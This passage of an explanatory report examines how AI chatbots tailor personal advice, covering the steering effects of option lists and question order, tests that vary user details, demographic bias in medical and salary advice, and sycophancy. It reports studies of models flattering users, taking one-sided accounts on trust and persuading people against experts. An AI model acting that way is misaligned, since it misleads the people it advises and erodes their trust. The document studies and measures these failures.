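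This tailoring did not change the substance of the advice. The AI could build a personal case for any of the six rankings, so its case was equally likely to sound personal whether or not the ranking suited the person. By Bayes' rule, a personal-sounding case was therefore no evidence that the ranking suited them, as in the bottom row of the earlier table.

In both conditions, the AI also asked people why they preferred their top choice, acknowledged strengths in the companies it ranked lower, and occasionally reminded them that the decision was theirs. Someone who scored the conversation only on these behaviors might have rated it highly.

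The trial has limits. Nobody invested any money, and people decided straight after the conversation. The fitted arguments changed how people ranked the companies, but they had no clear effect on how likely people said they were to invest. Since all the rankings were defensible, nobody can say that the people who changed their ranking ended up with a worse one.

Fitting the arguments to the person does not always work, either. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) gave 407 people in the UK a story about a city planning a flood barrier. Experts had recommended setting money aside for risks, and an AI argued that the experts were exaggerating. For some people, the AI explained its points using their job, studies or hobbies. When its tone was neutral, this made it about 7 points less persuasive on a 100-point scale of confidence in the experts. When it was warm and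 full of praise, the personal explanations did not make it less persuasive, but it was still no more persuasive than a neutral AI that left out the person's background.

The type of personal detail may explain the different results. A person's income and stage of life affect how they should invest, so an argument built on them sounds relevant. Someone's hobby has no bearing on a flood budget, and Yazan and colleagues suggest that an analogy with it may have diluted the argument or made the AI sound as if it was trying to persuade. But their AI had a large effect even without personal details. In every version, more than half of those who had first approved the experts' budget later rejected it.

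### How a list of options can steer

Listing options and their tradeoffs is supposed to protect people from this kind of pressure. Decision aids show that a carefully made list can help a great deal, but a chatbot's list looks much the same whether or not it was made carefully.

An assistant can also produce a list of options as easily as it can ask a question. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a test of whether assistants remember how users like to interact, treats the number of options as a setting that an assistant can change with each reply. On the low setting, the assistant gives only one recommendation. On the high setting, it compares at least two options and may either recommend one or leave the choice to the user. This is a sensible way to respect people's tastes, but a list of three options may show only that the assistant was using the high setting.

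The most effective way to steer someone with a list is to leave options off it. A chatbot that offers the start-up user a choice between resigning now and staying put omits other options, such as asking for a later start date, going part-time first or using the offer to negotiate a rise. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026), a study of AI agents that serve customers, scores an agent as failing if it doesn't disclose the available options, or if it mentions only one without indicating whether there are others. This rule is useful to a researcher who knows what the options are, but the user often doesn't know, and two options with tidy pros and cons can look complete.

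Adding weak options can have much the same effect as leaving out good ones. Suppose the list reads "resign today without notice, turn the offer down and never look back, or accept and give a month's notice". A sensible person would take only the last option, so the list is a recommendation. Calling it one would be more honest, because the user could then ask for the reasons and argue with them.

Descriptions steer people too, as the framing of risks can in genetic counselling. Similarly, the AI in the stock experiment opened by stressing the strengths of companies it ranked higher than the participant did, and the main risk of the participant's favourite. All of this came from information participants had already read. Among those who got neither personal arguments nor a personal style of conversation, 27% still changed their rankings. Some might have done so anyway after more thought, since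 the experiment had no group that reconsidered without talking to the AI.

The best evidence concerns the order in which answers are listed. Yan, Wang and colleagues surveyed more than 3,000 experienced American investors in 2020 (*FinTech Brings a Bias from Psychology Labs to a Two-trillion-dollar Market*, 2025). They asked how large a loss the investors could tolerate in a year on a $100,000 investment. When the largest loss, $40,000, was listed first, 39% chose it, compared with 28% when it was listed last.

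Reversing the order changed people's answers about values and attitudes, but not their answers to factual questions about circumstances, such as their age. People know how old they are, but they may not have a settled view on how much they could bear to lose until they see some figures.

Yan and colleagues then tested this on the clients of a Chinese robo-adviser, which sorts people into five risk categories based on their answers to 11 questions. They randomly assigned 7,141 clients to a questionnaire that listed either the most cautious or the boldest answers first. When the cautious answers came first, 48% of clients ended up in the riskiest category, compared with 57% when the boldest came first.

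Clients' investments differed too. Among those who bought the company's automated products, clients who saw the bold answers first put about 3,280 yuan more into the most aggressive strategy. The average purchase was about 27,840 yuan. Clients who saw the bold answers first were also slightly less likely to buy any of these products, perhaps because the suggested strategy seemed too risky.

The robo-adviser asked relevant questions, and anyone who checked would have found that its recommendations changed with the client's answers. But the order of the list had partly shaped those answers, so the advice was tailored to a preference that the questionnaire had helped create. Yan and colleagues point out that a company could use this to steer clients towards products that suit the company while the choice still looks like the client's own. A chatbot that asks how many months without pay the user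 could tolerate, and lists "twelve or more" first, could have the same effect without anyone intending it.

The order of options can also affect an AI's own choices. In *The Default Trap* (2026), AI agents handled simulated tasks for a shop and an airline that involved choosing from a list of accounts. Reversing the list cut how often they chose their usual default by 63 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model and the task. Choosing an account is much simpler than weighing two careers. Still, if a user pastes in two job offers and asks which is better, the chatbot's preference might depend partly on which came first, and it could then explain that preference with reasons drawn from the user's life.

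Any list will steer users to some degree, because something has to come first and something has to be left out. Shuffling the options for each user would stop a chatbot from steering everyone in the same direction, but whichever option came first would still influence each user. This is another reason to ask about values with open questions. When making a recommendation, a chatbot that favours one option should say which, and mention the best alternative it left off the list.

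### Can a question asked for show still help?

A question can help the user even if the chatbot doesn't use the answer. "How long could you live without a salary?" may prompt the start-up user to check their bank balance, which could settle the decision whatever the chatbot says next. Rogers's method relied on clients learning from their own answers. On this view, it hardly matters whether a chatbot asks out of habit or for a reason, as long as the question makes the user think.

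This is a good reply as far as the user's own thinking goes, since values clarification exercises probably owe some of their small benefit to the reflection itself. But asking a question gives the user no reason to trust the advice if the chatbot doesn't use the answer. If the user works out that they have only four months' rent and the chatbot ignores the figure, the user has learned something, but the recommendation is still a guess. The user may then credit the chatbot with the insight and follow the guess.

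Zheng and colleagues found that people missed more errors in the parts of a plan they had been asked about. They had considered the possibility that questions would make people more alert, since someone who has just thought about how to install a lock might read the paragraph on installation more closely. But a question about preferences encourages people to think about what they want, not to check whether the plan delivers it.

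Other kinds of question do encourage checking. Zheng and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which people became better at spotting flawed claims when an AI phrased its explanations as questions. They suggest that assistants could follow an answer with a question, for example by asking the user to compare a proposed schedule with their requirements. They did not test this, and companies may be reluctant to try it. Rahman and colleagues describe earlier research on interfaces that make people stop and think before accepting an AI's advice. Users gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most.

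In one conversation, a chatbot could ask questions both to get information it needs and to help the user check its advice. It would ask about salary and shares before recommending anything. After suggesting a January start in return for more shares, it would ask, "Does anything here clash with what you told me earlier?" That question takes the chatbot no effort and is little evidence of its quality, but it gives the user a reason to recheck the start date.

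## Can changing your details show whether advice is tailored to you?

A chatbot can make almost any recommendation sound personal. The AI in Rahman and colleagues' experiment did this with rankings it had not chosen to suit anyone. To look past the wording, a user can ask the same question in several new conversations, change one detail, and compare the recommendations.

The start-up user might write, "A start-up has offered me a job at 20% less pay. I rent, and I have no savings. Should I take it?" The other version changes "no savings" to "a year's expenses saved" and keeps everything else the same, so a consistent difference in the advice must come from the savings.

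Advice should change when a relevant detail changes, such as the user's savings, but not when an irrelevant one does. To check for irrelevant influences, the user could sign the message "Emily" and then "Greg", or add a few typos. Both checks are necessary because a chatbot that gives everyone the same advice would pass the second without taking the user's savings into account.

The detail you change has to be one that ought to affect the recommendation. A large change works better than a small one, because a sensible adviser might give the same advice to someone with five months' savings as to someone with six.

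The user should compare the recommendations, not the wording. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes replies that mention the user's job or mood but hardly change in substance. A reply that opens with "Since you have nothing to fall back on" may give the same advice as the reply to the other version of the question. Asking the chatbot to finish with "stay" or "leave" makes replies easier to compare, but rules out answers such as "ask for a later start date".

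### Why each version needs several runs

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same message can produce different advice. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for testing which brands chatbots recommend, cites evidence that replies vary even on the setting meant to remove this randomness. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu and M. (2026) reran unchanged prompts with a medical AI agent. Its decision differed in 8.7% of pairs of runs. The rate ranged from 2.2% for decisions about moving a patient to intensive care, up to 17.9% for decisions about caution with controlled drugs.

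Suppose the start-up user runs each version ten times and gets these results:

| | "Stay" | "Leave" |
|---|---|---|
| No savings | 8 | 2 |
| A year's expenses saved | 2 | 8 |

Fisher's exact test shows how surprising this would be if the savings made no difference. In that case, the ten "stay" replies could have fallen anywhere among the 20 runs. The probability of a split at least this uneven is

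$$p = 2 \times \frac{\binom{10}{8}\binom{10}{2} + \binom{10}{9}\binom{10}{1} + \binom{10}{10}\binom{10}{0}}{\binom{20}{10}} = \frac{4{,}252}{184{,}756} \approx 0.02$$

The top of the fraction counts the ways to get eight, nine or ten "stay" replies in the version without savings, and the bottom counts all the possible arrangements. Doubling the fraction includes equally uneven splits the other way. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 2% of the time, so it is good evidence that the chatbot responded to the savings. A split of 7 and 3 would be much weaker evidence, because a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 18% of the time.

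The user would learn very little from running each version once. A chatbot that ignored the savings and picked "stay" half the time would give different answers to the two versions half the time, while one that responded to savings, at the rates in the table, would give the same answer to both 32% of the time.

It is also better to compare the two shares of "stay" replies than to count how often pairs of replies disagree. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are those shares, Bellibatlu and M. show that a real difference adds only its square to the rate of disagreement:

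$$\text{disagreement between versions} = \text{average disagreement within versions} + (p_1 - p_2)^2$$

In the example, this is 0.32 + 0.36 = 0.68, so the effect of savings is obvious. But if the shares were 55% and 45%, changing the savings would raise the disagreement only from 49.5% to 50.5%, and anyone counting mismatches would probably miss it.

Ten runs of each version can reveal only large differences. If each version produced eight "stay" replies, the chatbot's long-run rates could still differ by 20 or 30 points. This matters most for irrelevant details, where the user hopes to find no difference. Testing many details can also produce false positives, because at the usual 5% threshold up to one irrelevant detail in 20 will seem to matter by chance.

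### Financial advisers and the duty to tailor

Financial regulations require advice to be *suitable*, which means that it must follow from the client's goals, circumstances and willingness to take risk. *One Size Fits None* (Ross and Lo, 2026) says a suitable recommendation must reflect the client's risk tolerance, age, income, how long they can invest for, and how soon they may need the money. Advisers therefore have to ask clients about these details.

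The Canadian advisers studied by Foerster and colleagues had their clients' details on file, yet the adviser's identity explained more of the variation in portfolio risk than the client's traits did. The 2017 published version reports the same pattern. Advisers mattered even more for the share of a client's equity money that went into Canadian funds, where the adviser's identity explained nearly 28% of the variation and client traits explained 4%. Self-employed clients held slightly more in equities than other clients, although standard theory recommends less because their incomes are less secure.

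Clients who changed advisers allow the reverse test, in which the client stays the same and the adviser varies. Among them, lasting differences between clients explained 30% of the variation in risk, and adding the adviser's identity raised this to 45%. The average client in the study paid nearly 2.7% of their assets a year in fees, which is a lot for advice with so little tailoring.

An experiment can separate the adviser's influence from the client's more cleanly. In *Do Financial Advisors Have Different Beliefs than Lay People?*, Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues (2024) gave professional and lay advisers randomly assigned descriptions of investors. Both groups' advice varied with the investor's traits broadly as portfolio theory recommends, but it also varied with the adviser's own traits. The professionals' advice tended to depend more than lay people's on the client's traits, and also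 more on the adviser's own income and risk aversion.

According to *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026), Llama leaned towards caution by default and GPT was moderately aggressive. All the models adjusted when the researchers described a particular client, but by different amounts. A user's choice of chatbot may therefore affect the advice much as a choice of adviser does.

### How models respond to a client's answers

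Ross and Lo tested whether models use all the information needed to recommend suitable investments. They invented 1,000 clients whose traits varied almost independently, and had four OpenAI models build each client a portfolio from 20 products. They then fitted simpler statistical models to see which traits predicted the portfolios. This approach assumes only that the right portfolio should depend on more than one fact about the client, so nobody has to know what the right portfolio is.

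They measured how far a recommendation depended on a few traits by squaring each trait's share of the predictive weight, *s*, and adding up the squares:

$$FC = \sum_j s_j^2$$

The score is 1 if a single trait carries all the weight, and 0.1 if ten traits count equally. GPT-4o scored 0.78 for stocks. In most of the models, the client's stated risk tolerance carried 57–88% of the weight and income barely counted, so mentioning a low income would have changed the portfolio very little. GPT-5.4 spread the weight more evenly than the other three models.

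In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) ran almost exactly the test described above. They used a survey that asked the same Americans in 2007 and again in 2009 how willing they were to take financial risks. They then asked seven current models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, how much of their money 800 of these households should hold in stocks. They changed only the risk answer and kept every other fact at its 2007 value.

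When the answer differed, the recommended share moved by an average of 24 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with 0.6 to 4.2 points when the researchers repeated an identical prompt. The models used the answer, but they may have relied on it too much. In the full survey sample, 41% of people chose a different answer after two years. The financial crisis had changed some people's minds, but people also answer such questions inconsistently. Two clients with the same underlying attitude could therefore get very different portfolios.

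In another test, Bakshi and colleagues described 100 households at every level of a 0–10 risk scale. At level 0, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks for any of them, whatever their age or wealth. A test of these models that changes only the client's age might therefore show no tailoring at one risk level and a lot at another.

The researchers also tried to make the advice steadier. Warning the models that people answer the risk question inconsistently had a bad side effect: it raised the recommended share of stocks from 4% to 22% for clients who had refused all risk. A clarifying question worked much better. The models saw the client's earlier answer, a new one that differed by one level, and a scripted exchange about the difference. If the client said the new answer was a mistake, the unwanted change in advice fell from 33.5 points to 1.9. If the client confirmed it, the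 models still adjusted their advice. Real clients would often be less clear, but the result supports asking people about a surprising answer before acting on it.

Checking the advice given to each client also helps to distinguish tailored advice from merely cautious advice. A chatbot that tells everyone to save more before joining a start-up can seem prudent without taking anyone's savings into account. *Financial advice behavior* (Baeckström and Matkovskyy, 2025) compared the portfolios that human advisers and language models recommended for hypothetical clients. King's College London concludes in *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* that testers should examine each model client by client and not mistake caution for suitability.

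### Three models with one reassuring manner

An adviser can also adapt their manner to the person, comforting someone in a crisis or challenging someone who is avoiding the truth. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) took 1,280 situations posted on Reddit and compared human replies with those from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Another model sorted the replies into five types: supportive, constructively challenging, neutral and practical, overindulgent, and harsh without being helpful.

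Only 46.2% of the human replies were of the supportive type, compared with 91.3–99.8% of the models' replies. The researchers summarized the variety with an "effective number" of types, where *p* is the share of replies of each type:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

This number is 1 if every reply is the same type and 5 if all five types are equally common. It was 3.87 for the human replies and between 1.01 and 1.45 for the models.

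A chatbot can be equally reassuring when it tells one person to leave a job and another to stay, so these results don't show that the models recommended the same thing to everyone. The whole situation also changed from post to post, so the results can't show which details the human advisers were responding to. But a chatbot that reassures people in nearly every situation probably fails to challenge some people who need to be challenged.

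More variety did not by itself improve the advice. When Kumar and colleagues trained a small model to imitate the human replies, its replies became as varied in manner as the human ones, but many of its challenges were merely cynical. In a blind comparison, 178 people experienced in giving advice ranked the imitations above the original model's replies only about a quarter of the time. A later version learned from the human replies when to comfort and when to challenge, but wrote its own advice. It then received further training on quality. A second group of raters expected its advice to help more in the long run than the original model's, but also saw more potential for harm.

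### When details that shouldn't matter change the advice

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, tested whether irrelevant details affect medical advice. They altered about 200 patient messages in nine ways without changing the clinical facts, and had four models, including GPT-4, advise on each version. They excluded conditions for which gender would matter. The table shows how the changes affected advice on whether to manage a problem at home, in percentage points above the rate when the researchers asked about the original message again.

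| Change to the message | Advice on self-care changed | Wrongly switched to self-care |
|---|---|---|
| Dramatic language | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.9 |

The results for tone are open to some doubt. A language model rewrote those messages and may have changed more than the tone, and a doctor might reasonably take a patient's uncertainty into account. But adding extra spaces also changed the advice, even though they carry no medical information.

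Doctors seem less sensitive than AI models to such changes. *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* (MIT News) reports follow-up work in which the changes did not affect clinicians' accuracy. In *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), 36 medical students judged similar cases, and changes of gender or style affected their decisions less than the models'. But the students' decisions changed more than the models' when an AI had turned the case into a summary or a conversation.

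Those models are now old, but newer ones can also react to details that shouldn't matter. A 2024 audit tested ChatGPT's salary advice by varying the candidate's pronouns, and *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) later reported a much larger test of four models. It used 80,000 requests for negotiation advice, with candidates who had the same qualifications but men's or women's names and pronouns. Every model recommended higher salary targets for men. The average gap ranged from $1,594 for Llama 3.3 to $15,915 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

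The models also gave remote work and parental leave a higher priority for women, and company shares and relocation help a higher priority for men. The requests didn't mention children or what the candidate wanted from the job, so the models were guessing people's values from their gender. A chatbot could avoid this by asking, "What matters most to you in this offer?"

An ordinary user could easily miss gaps like these. A user needs roughly 16/*d*² runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of *d* standard deviations. The salary gaps ranged from 0.14 to 0.56 standard deviations. If the user's results varied as much as those in the study, the user would need about 50 runs of each version for the largest gap and about 800 for the smallest.

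Other audits have found less bias. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested 17 models in 24 configurations on descriptions of patients in pain, changing only the patient's race and sex. After they corrected for the number of tests, none of 1,386 comparisons showed a difference. Without that correction, chance could have produced about 70 apparent differences. But the share of replies giving the same reference patient a high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93%, depending on the model and its settings. A smaller study in the same paper could not rule out differences of about 20 points between groups in opioid decisions, so some bias may remain.

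*AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) shows why it matters to change only one detail. The researchers collected requests for financial advice from about 1,000 Americans and found that GPT-5.2 recommended holding more in stocks to men than to women. They then attached gender labels at random to requests that didn't mention gender. About a third of the gap came from the label, and the rest from differences in what men and women had written. Labels for race had almost no effect.

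### What the test can miss

Users can only vary details they think of. Someone who doesn't know that their contract bars them from joining a competitor won't test whether the chatbot takes that into account. One partial remedy is to ask the chatbot which facts would change its recommendation, then vary those to see whether the advice changes, though its list may be incomplete.

It can also be hard to decide whether a detail is relevant. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026) asked six models how to quit smoking on behalf of 12 invented people. Every model mentioned prescription medicines less often to teenagers than to adults, by 32 to 67 percentage points. This difference may be justified, because these medicines are not recommended for minors. But that guidance reflects a lack of evidence, not proof of harm, so experts could disagree about how much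 to tell a 16-year-old. Five of the models also gave fewer facts to people who claimed expertise. But the invented experts had different smoking histories from the novices, so Yousefi and colleagues could not say that expertise was the cause.

Stored memory can spoil the comparison even in a new conversation. If the chatbot remembers that the user has four months' rent saved, both versions of the message may conflict with that. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes sample instructions for an assistant to look for ways to use what it knows about the user, even when answering general questions. Turning memory off solves this, but the user is then testing a different assistant from the one that normally advises them. If memory stays on, the chatbot may also store the invented details and use them later.

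Even a clear result doesn't show that the advice is good. If the chatbot had told users without savings to leave and users with savings to stay, the table would have been reversed and Fisher's test would have given the same *p* of 0.02. The user still has to read the reasons and judge whether the advice changed in a sensible direction.

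## Does asking about values lead to advice that flatters?

A user who tests a chatbot by changing details can also change the answer they seem to hope for. They could ask twice whether to leave their job, keeping the savings, salary and contract the same but ending one message with "I can't wait to start" and the other with "I'd honestly rather stay." If the chatbot recommends leaving in reply to the first message and staying in reply to the second, it is probably telling the user what they want to hear.

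A chatbot that asks about values invites users to say more about what they want, which could make its advice more flattering. How much more depends partly on what they reveal.

### Values, leanings and accounts

Suppose a chatbot asks the start-up user what matters most to them, and they answer, "Freedom. My manager blocks everything I suggest, and I can't wait to get out." That answer contains a value (freedom), a leaning towards one option (leaving) and the user's own account of events (the manager blocks everything).

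| | How it can lead to flattery | What a good adviser does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Value | The chatbot praises whichever option sounds free | Checks which job would really give the user more freedom |
| Leaning | The chatbot can tell which answer would please | Asks what lies behind it |
| Account | The chatbot has no other version of events | Asks how the manager would describe the problem |

Fitting advice to values is legitimate because values help to determine which option is best for the user. Hoping for an answer does not make that answer any better. Write *v* for the user's values and *c* for their circumstances. One way to measure flattery is then

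$$P(\text{"leave"} \mid v, c, \text{hopes to leave}) - P(\text{"leave"} \mid v, c, \text{hopes to stay})$$

This is how much more often the chatbot recommends leaving when only the user's hope has changed. It should be close to zero, though a change in *v* can properly change the advice.

Suppose the user has two children and four months' rent saved, puts security first, and hopes to hear "go for it". The start-up has enough cash for eight months. Advice that fits the user's values might be to stay for now and ask whether the offer will still be open after the next funding round. A flattering reply might instead be that "real security comes from learning new skills, so go for it". This sounds tailored because it mentions security, but it redefines security to support the answer the user wanted.

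A user's leaning can still be a clue to what they value. If they feel relieved whenever they imagine resigning, something about their job may be making them miserable. An adviser who asks what that is can take the answer into account without simply approving the resignation.

An adviser can also accept that freedom matters most to someone and still point out that a start-up with six employees may offer very little of it. *OP-Bench* (2026) uses the term "value-level sycophancy" for a related failure, in which an assistant takes the user's side in moral or social dilemmas whatever the situation.

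### Do people have values before anyone asks?

All of this assumes that users have values before they are asked about them. In *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995), the psychologist Paul Slovic argues that people often form their preferences while answering questions about them. He thinks the evidence supports this view over the idea that the questions reveal preferences people already had.

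Some of that evidence comes from a Las Vegas casino, where Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein offered people pairs of bets. In one pair, the safer bet had an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The riskier bet had a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Their average values were

$$\tfrac{11}{12}\times 12 - \tfrac{1}{12}\times 24 = 9 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac{2}{12}\times 79 - \tfrac{10}{12}\times 5 = 9$$

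Both bets were worth nine chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, people priced the riskier one higher about 88% of the time. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% priced the riskier one higher. According to Slovic, people setting a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it enough for the odds, whereas people choosing between bets focus more on the odds.

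The same thing happens with sooner and later payments, which are closer to the start-up user's choice between salary and shares. In another experiment, people chose $1,600 in a year and a half over $2,500 in five years 74% of the time, but put a higher cash price on the later payment 75% of the time. A chatbot that asks "Would you rather have a higher salary or more shares?" might therefore conclude that a user prefers salary, while one that asks "How much salary would you give up for these shares?" might conclude that the same user cares a lot about shares.

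Leading questions make flattery harder to detect. A chatbot that knows the user wants to leave might ask, "What excites you about the start-up?" The user lists some reasons, and the chatbot recommends leaving. The advice follows from what the user said, but the chatbot asked only for reasons to leave. The order of the answers in a questionnaire can have a similar effect, as it did for the robo-adviser's clients.

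One reply is that many values are stable. Someone who won't move away from a sick parent will probably say so however the question is worded. The casino bets had the same average value, so small influences could easily change which one people preferred. People are also more likely to make up their preferences on the spot when the tradeoff is unfamiliar, and few people have ever had to compare a salary with shares in a start-up.

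Reflection can also improve preferences that are less settled. Slovic reports that economists eliminated these reversals in markets where people made repeated choices, got feedback and paid heavily for being inconsistent. A chatbot can't recreate those conditions for a career move, because people seldom repeat one and feedback on it is slow. But it can ask about salary and shares in both ways and point out any conflict: "You said you'd rather have the salary, but you'd give up a lot of it for the shares. Which is closer to how you feel?" The small benefit of values clarification exercises suggests that this kind of thinking helps somewhat, though consistent answers may still be wrong.

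### How often chatbots side with the user

The best-known evidence on flattering advice comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026). Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 models on general requests for advice, statements about harmful acts, and Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models affirmed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. This figure seems to be in percentage points, since the gap was 48 points for general requests and 51 for the Reddit posts, where the human rate was zero by design.

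These rates cover only replies that clearly approved or disapproved. For general requests, that left a median of 885 usable replies per model out of 3,027. A reply that only asked questions would probably have counted as neutral and been excluded, so the results are weak evidence about chatbots that ask before they advise. The models tested were available by the summer of 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

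Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI over eight rounds. The table shows the difference in ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, between people whose AI took their side and the others.

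| | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Their own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willing to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

Participants whose AI had disagreed with them apologised or admitted fault in 75% of their letters to the other person, compared with 50% of letters from those whose AI had taken their side.

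These experiments had no neutral condition. In the conversations about real conflicts, the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025 preprint). Some of the difference may therefore come from the critical AI making people doubt themselves. Nobody checked who was at fault in those conflicts either, so some participants who felt they were in the right may have been correct.

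Flattery was also hard to recognize. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* reports that participants thought the agreeable and critical AIs were equally objective. One reason may be that models seldom told users outright that they were right. For example, a model told a user who had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed that his behavior seemed to stem from "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship". A model could similarly describe a start-up user's rash resignation as a considered commitment to growth.

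Participants rated the agreeable replies 9–15% higher for quality, and Cheng and colleagues worry that companies therefore have little reason to reduce flattery. The pressure to flatter may be weaker in the data companies use for training. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of human ratings. Raters preferred the more agreeable reply more often, but only by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and the gap was often largest where the user had a valid point.

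Anthropic used an automated grader to look for flattery in real conversations where people asked for guidance. It found flattery in 9% of them overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic's examples include telling someone that quitting their job tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call", and agreeing that a partner is "definitely gaslighting" the user after hearing only one side.

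Claude was also more likely to flatter people who pushed back, doing so in 18% of those conversations compared with 9% of the others. People pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations and in an average of 15% elsewhere. But if the 18% and 9% rates held for every topic, the extra pushback would raise the rate for relationships by only about half a percentage point:

$$(0.21 - 0.15) \times (18 - 9) \approx 0.5$$

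Most of the gap between 25% and 9% must therefore have another cause. One-sided accounts are a good candidate, because a relationship conversation usually concerns someone who isn't there to give their side. Anthropic used Claude to grade Claude, so the exact rates are uncertain. These rates can't be compared with the 49-point gap, because Anthropic included every request for guidance, while Cheng and colleagues counted only replies that took a clear stance.

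### Does knowing more about the user increase flattery?

If personal information makes chatbots more agreeable, asking about values might too. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), 38 American students used a chatbot for two weeks. The researchers then gave five models ten scenarios based on Reddit posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest the user had done anything wrong.

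Each model answered with no background, with a student's past conversations, and with a memory profile summarizing those conversations. The table's last two columns show the change in percentage points.

| | Sycophantic with no background | With past conversations | With a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
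| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no clear change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no clear change | no clear change |

The memory profiles had the largest effects, but they came with an instruction to personalize the reply. Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the information in the profiles. Two other findings support this. Flattery did not clearly increase when a model understood the student's personality better, and three models became more agreeable even after reading long conversations that had nothing to do with the student.

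Political values did matter in a separate test, where students thought policy explanations from two of the models were closer to their own views when the model had correctly worked out their politics. That closeness may be useful in career advice, but it is a problem in an explanation of tax policy that is supposed to be neutral.

*Recalling Too Well* (2026) also found that memory systems made models more sycophantic than plain chat history did, mainly because of the step that extracts memories from conversations. The study used factual questions that the user had misconceptions about. A summary might record what the user believes but leave out the discussion that cast doubt on it.

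Bhattacharjee and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of personal information. They tested 14 models with invented users and counted only inappropriate agreement, such as accepting a false claim. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message increased such agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so extra text alone doesn't explain the increase.

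The user's apparent openness to disagreement seemed to matter more. Without a profile, models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14% from users who seemed open to it. These messages differed in other ways too, so the gap may overstate the effect of openness. But it fits the idea that a user's firm leaning creates more pressure to agree than background information does.

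Other evidence suggests that personal information can make advice warmer but also more likely to challenge how the user sees the problem. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, gave nine models 250 personal questions, with and without a description of the user's background and personality. Another model compared each pair of replies and judged the personalized one more emotionally validating 66% of the time, but more accepting of the user's framing of the problem only 27% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

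Advice that challenges users more isn't necessarily better. The researchers assigned the personalities at random, so a model might tell an "anxious" user that the problem is anxiety when it is actually the job. In another test, simulated users argued for a short-term preference that conflicted with a long-term goal, such as wanting extreme workouts while trying to avoid injury. The model increasingly gave in over ten rounds. Giving it a profile of the user made no clear difference, but it gave in more often when users supported their arguments with personal experiences.

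None of these studies tests whether asking about values, by itself, leads to flattery. The researchers supplied profiles or past conversations, which mixed values with jobs, personalities and tastes. To test this, researchers could randomly assign users with the same values, circumstances and hopes to a chatbot that asks about values, one that asks about circumstances, or one that asks nothing. They could then compare how closely the advice follows the users' hopes. Without such a test, it is reasonable to suspect that asking about values carries some risk of flattery, but there is stronger evidence that chatbots flatter users who reveal their leanings, push back or give one-sided accounts.

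Companies could also create the problem during training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI write grading instructions for 20 admirable qualities, chosen because they seemed likely to reward agreement. The instructions for "user-centricity" rewarded replies that treated users as the authority on their own situation, which sounds much like leaving the decision to them. A small model trained to show these 20 qualities agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when trained to show their opposites. The effect is modest, and 20 randomly chosen qualities had mixed effects. Still, a company that wants its chatbot to respect users' values should make clear that this doesn't mean accepting their version of the facts.

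### Ways to reduce flattery

Anthropic tried to reduce flattery through training. It identified ways people push back in relationship conversations, such as criticizing Claude's first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail. It then wrote artificial scenarios that followed these patterns. Claude produced two replies to each scenario, and another copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's guidelines.

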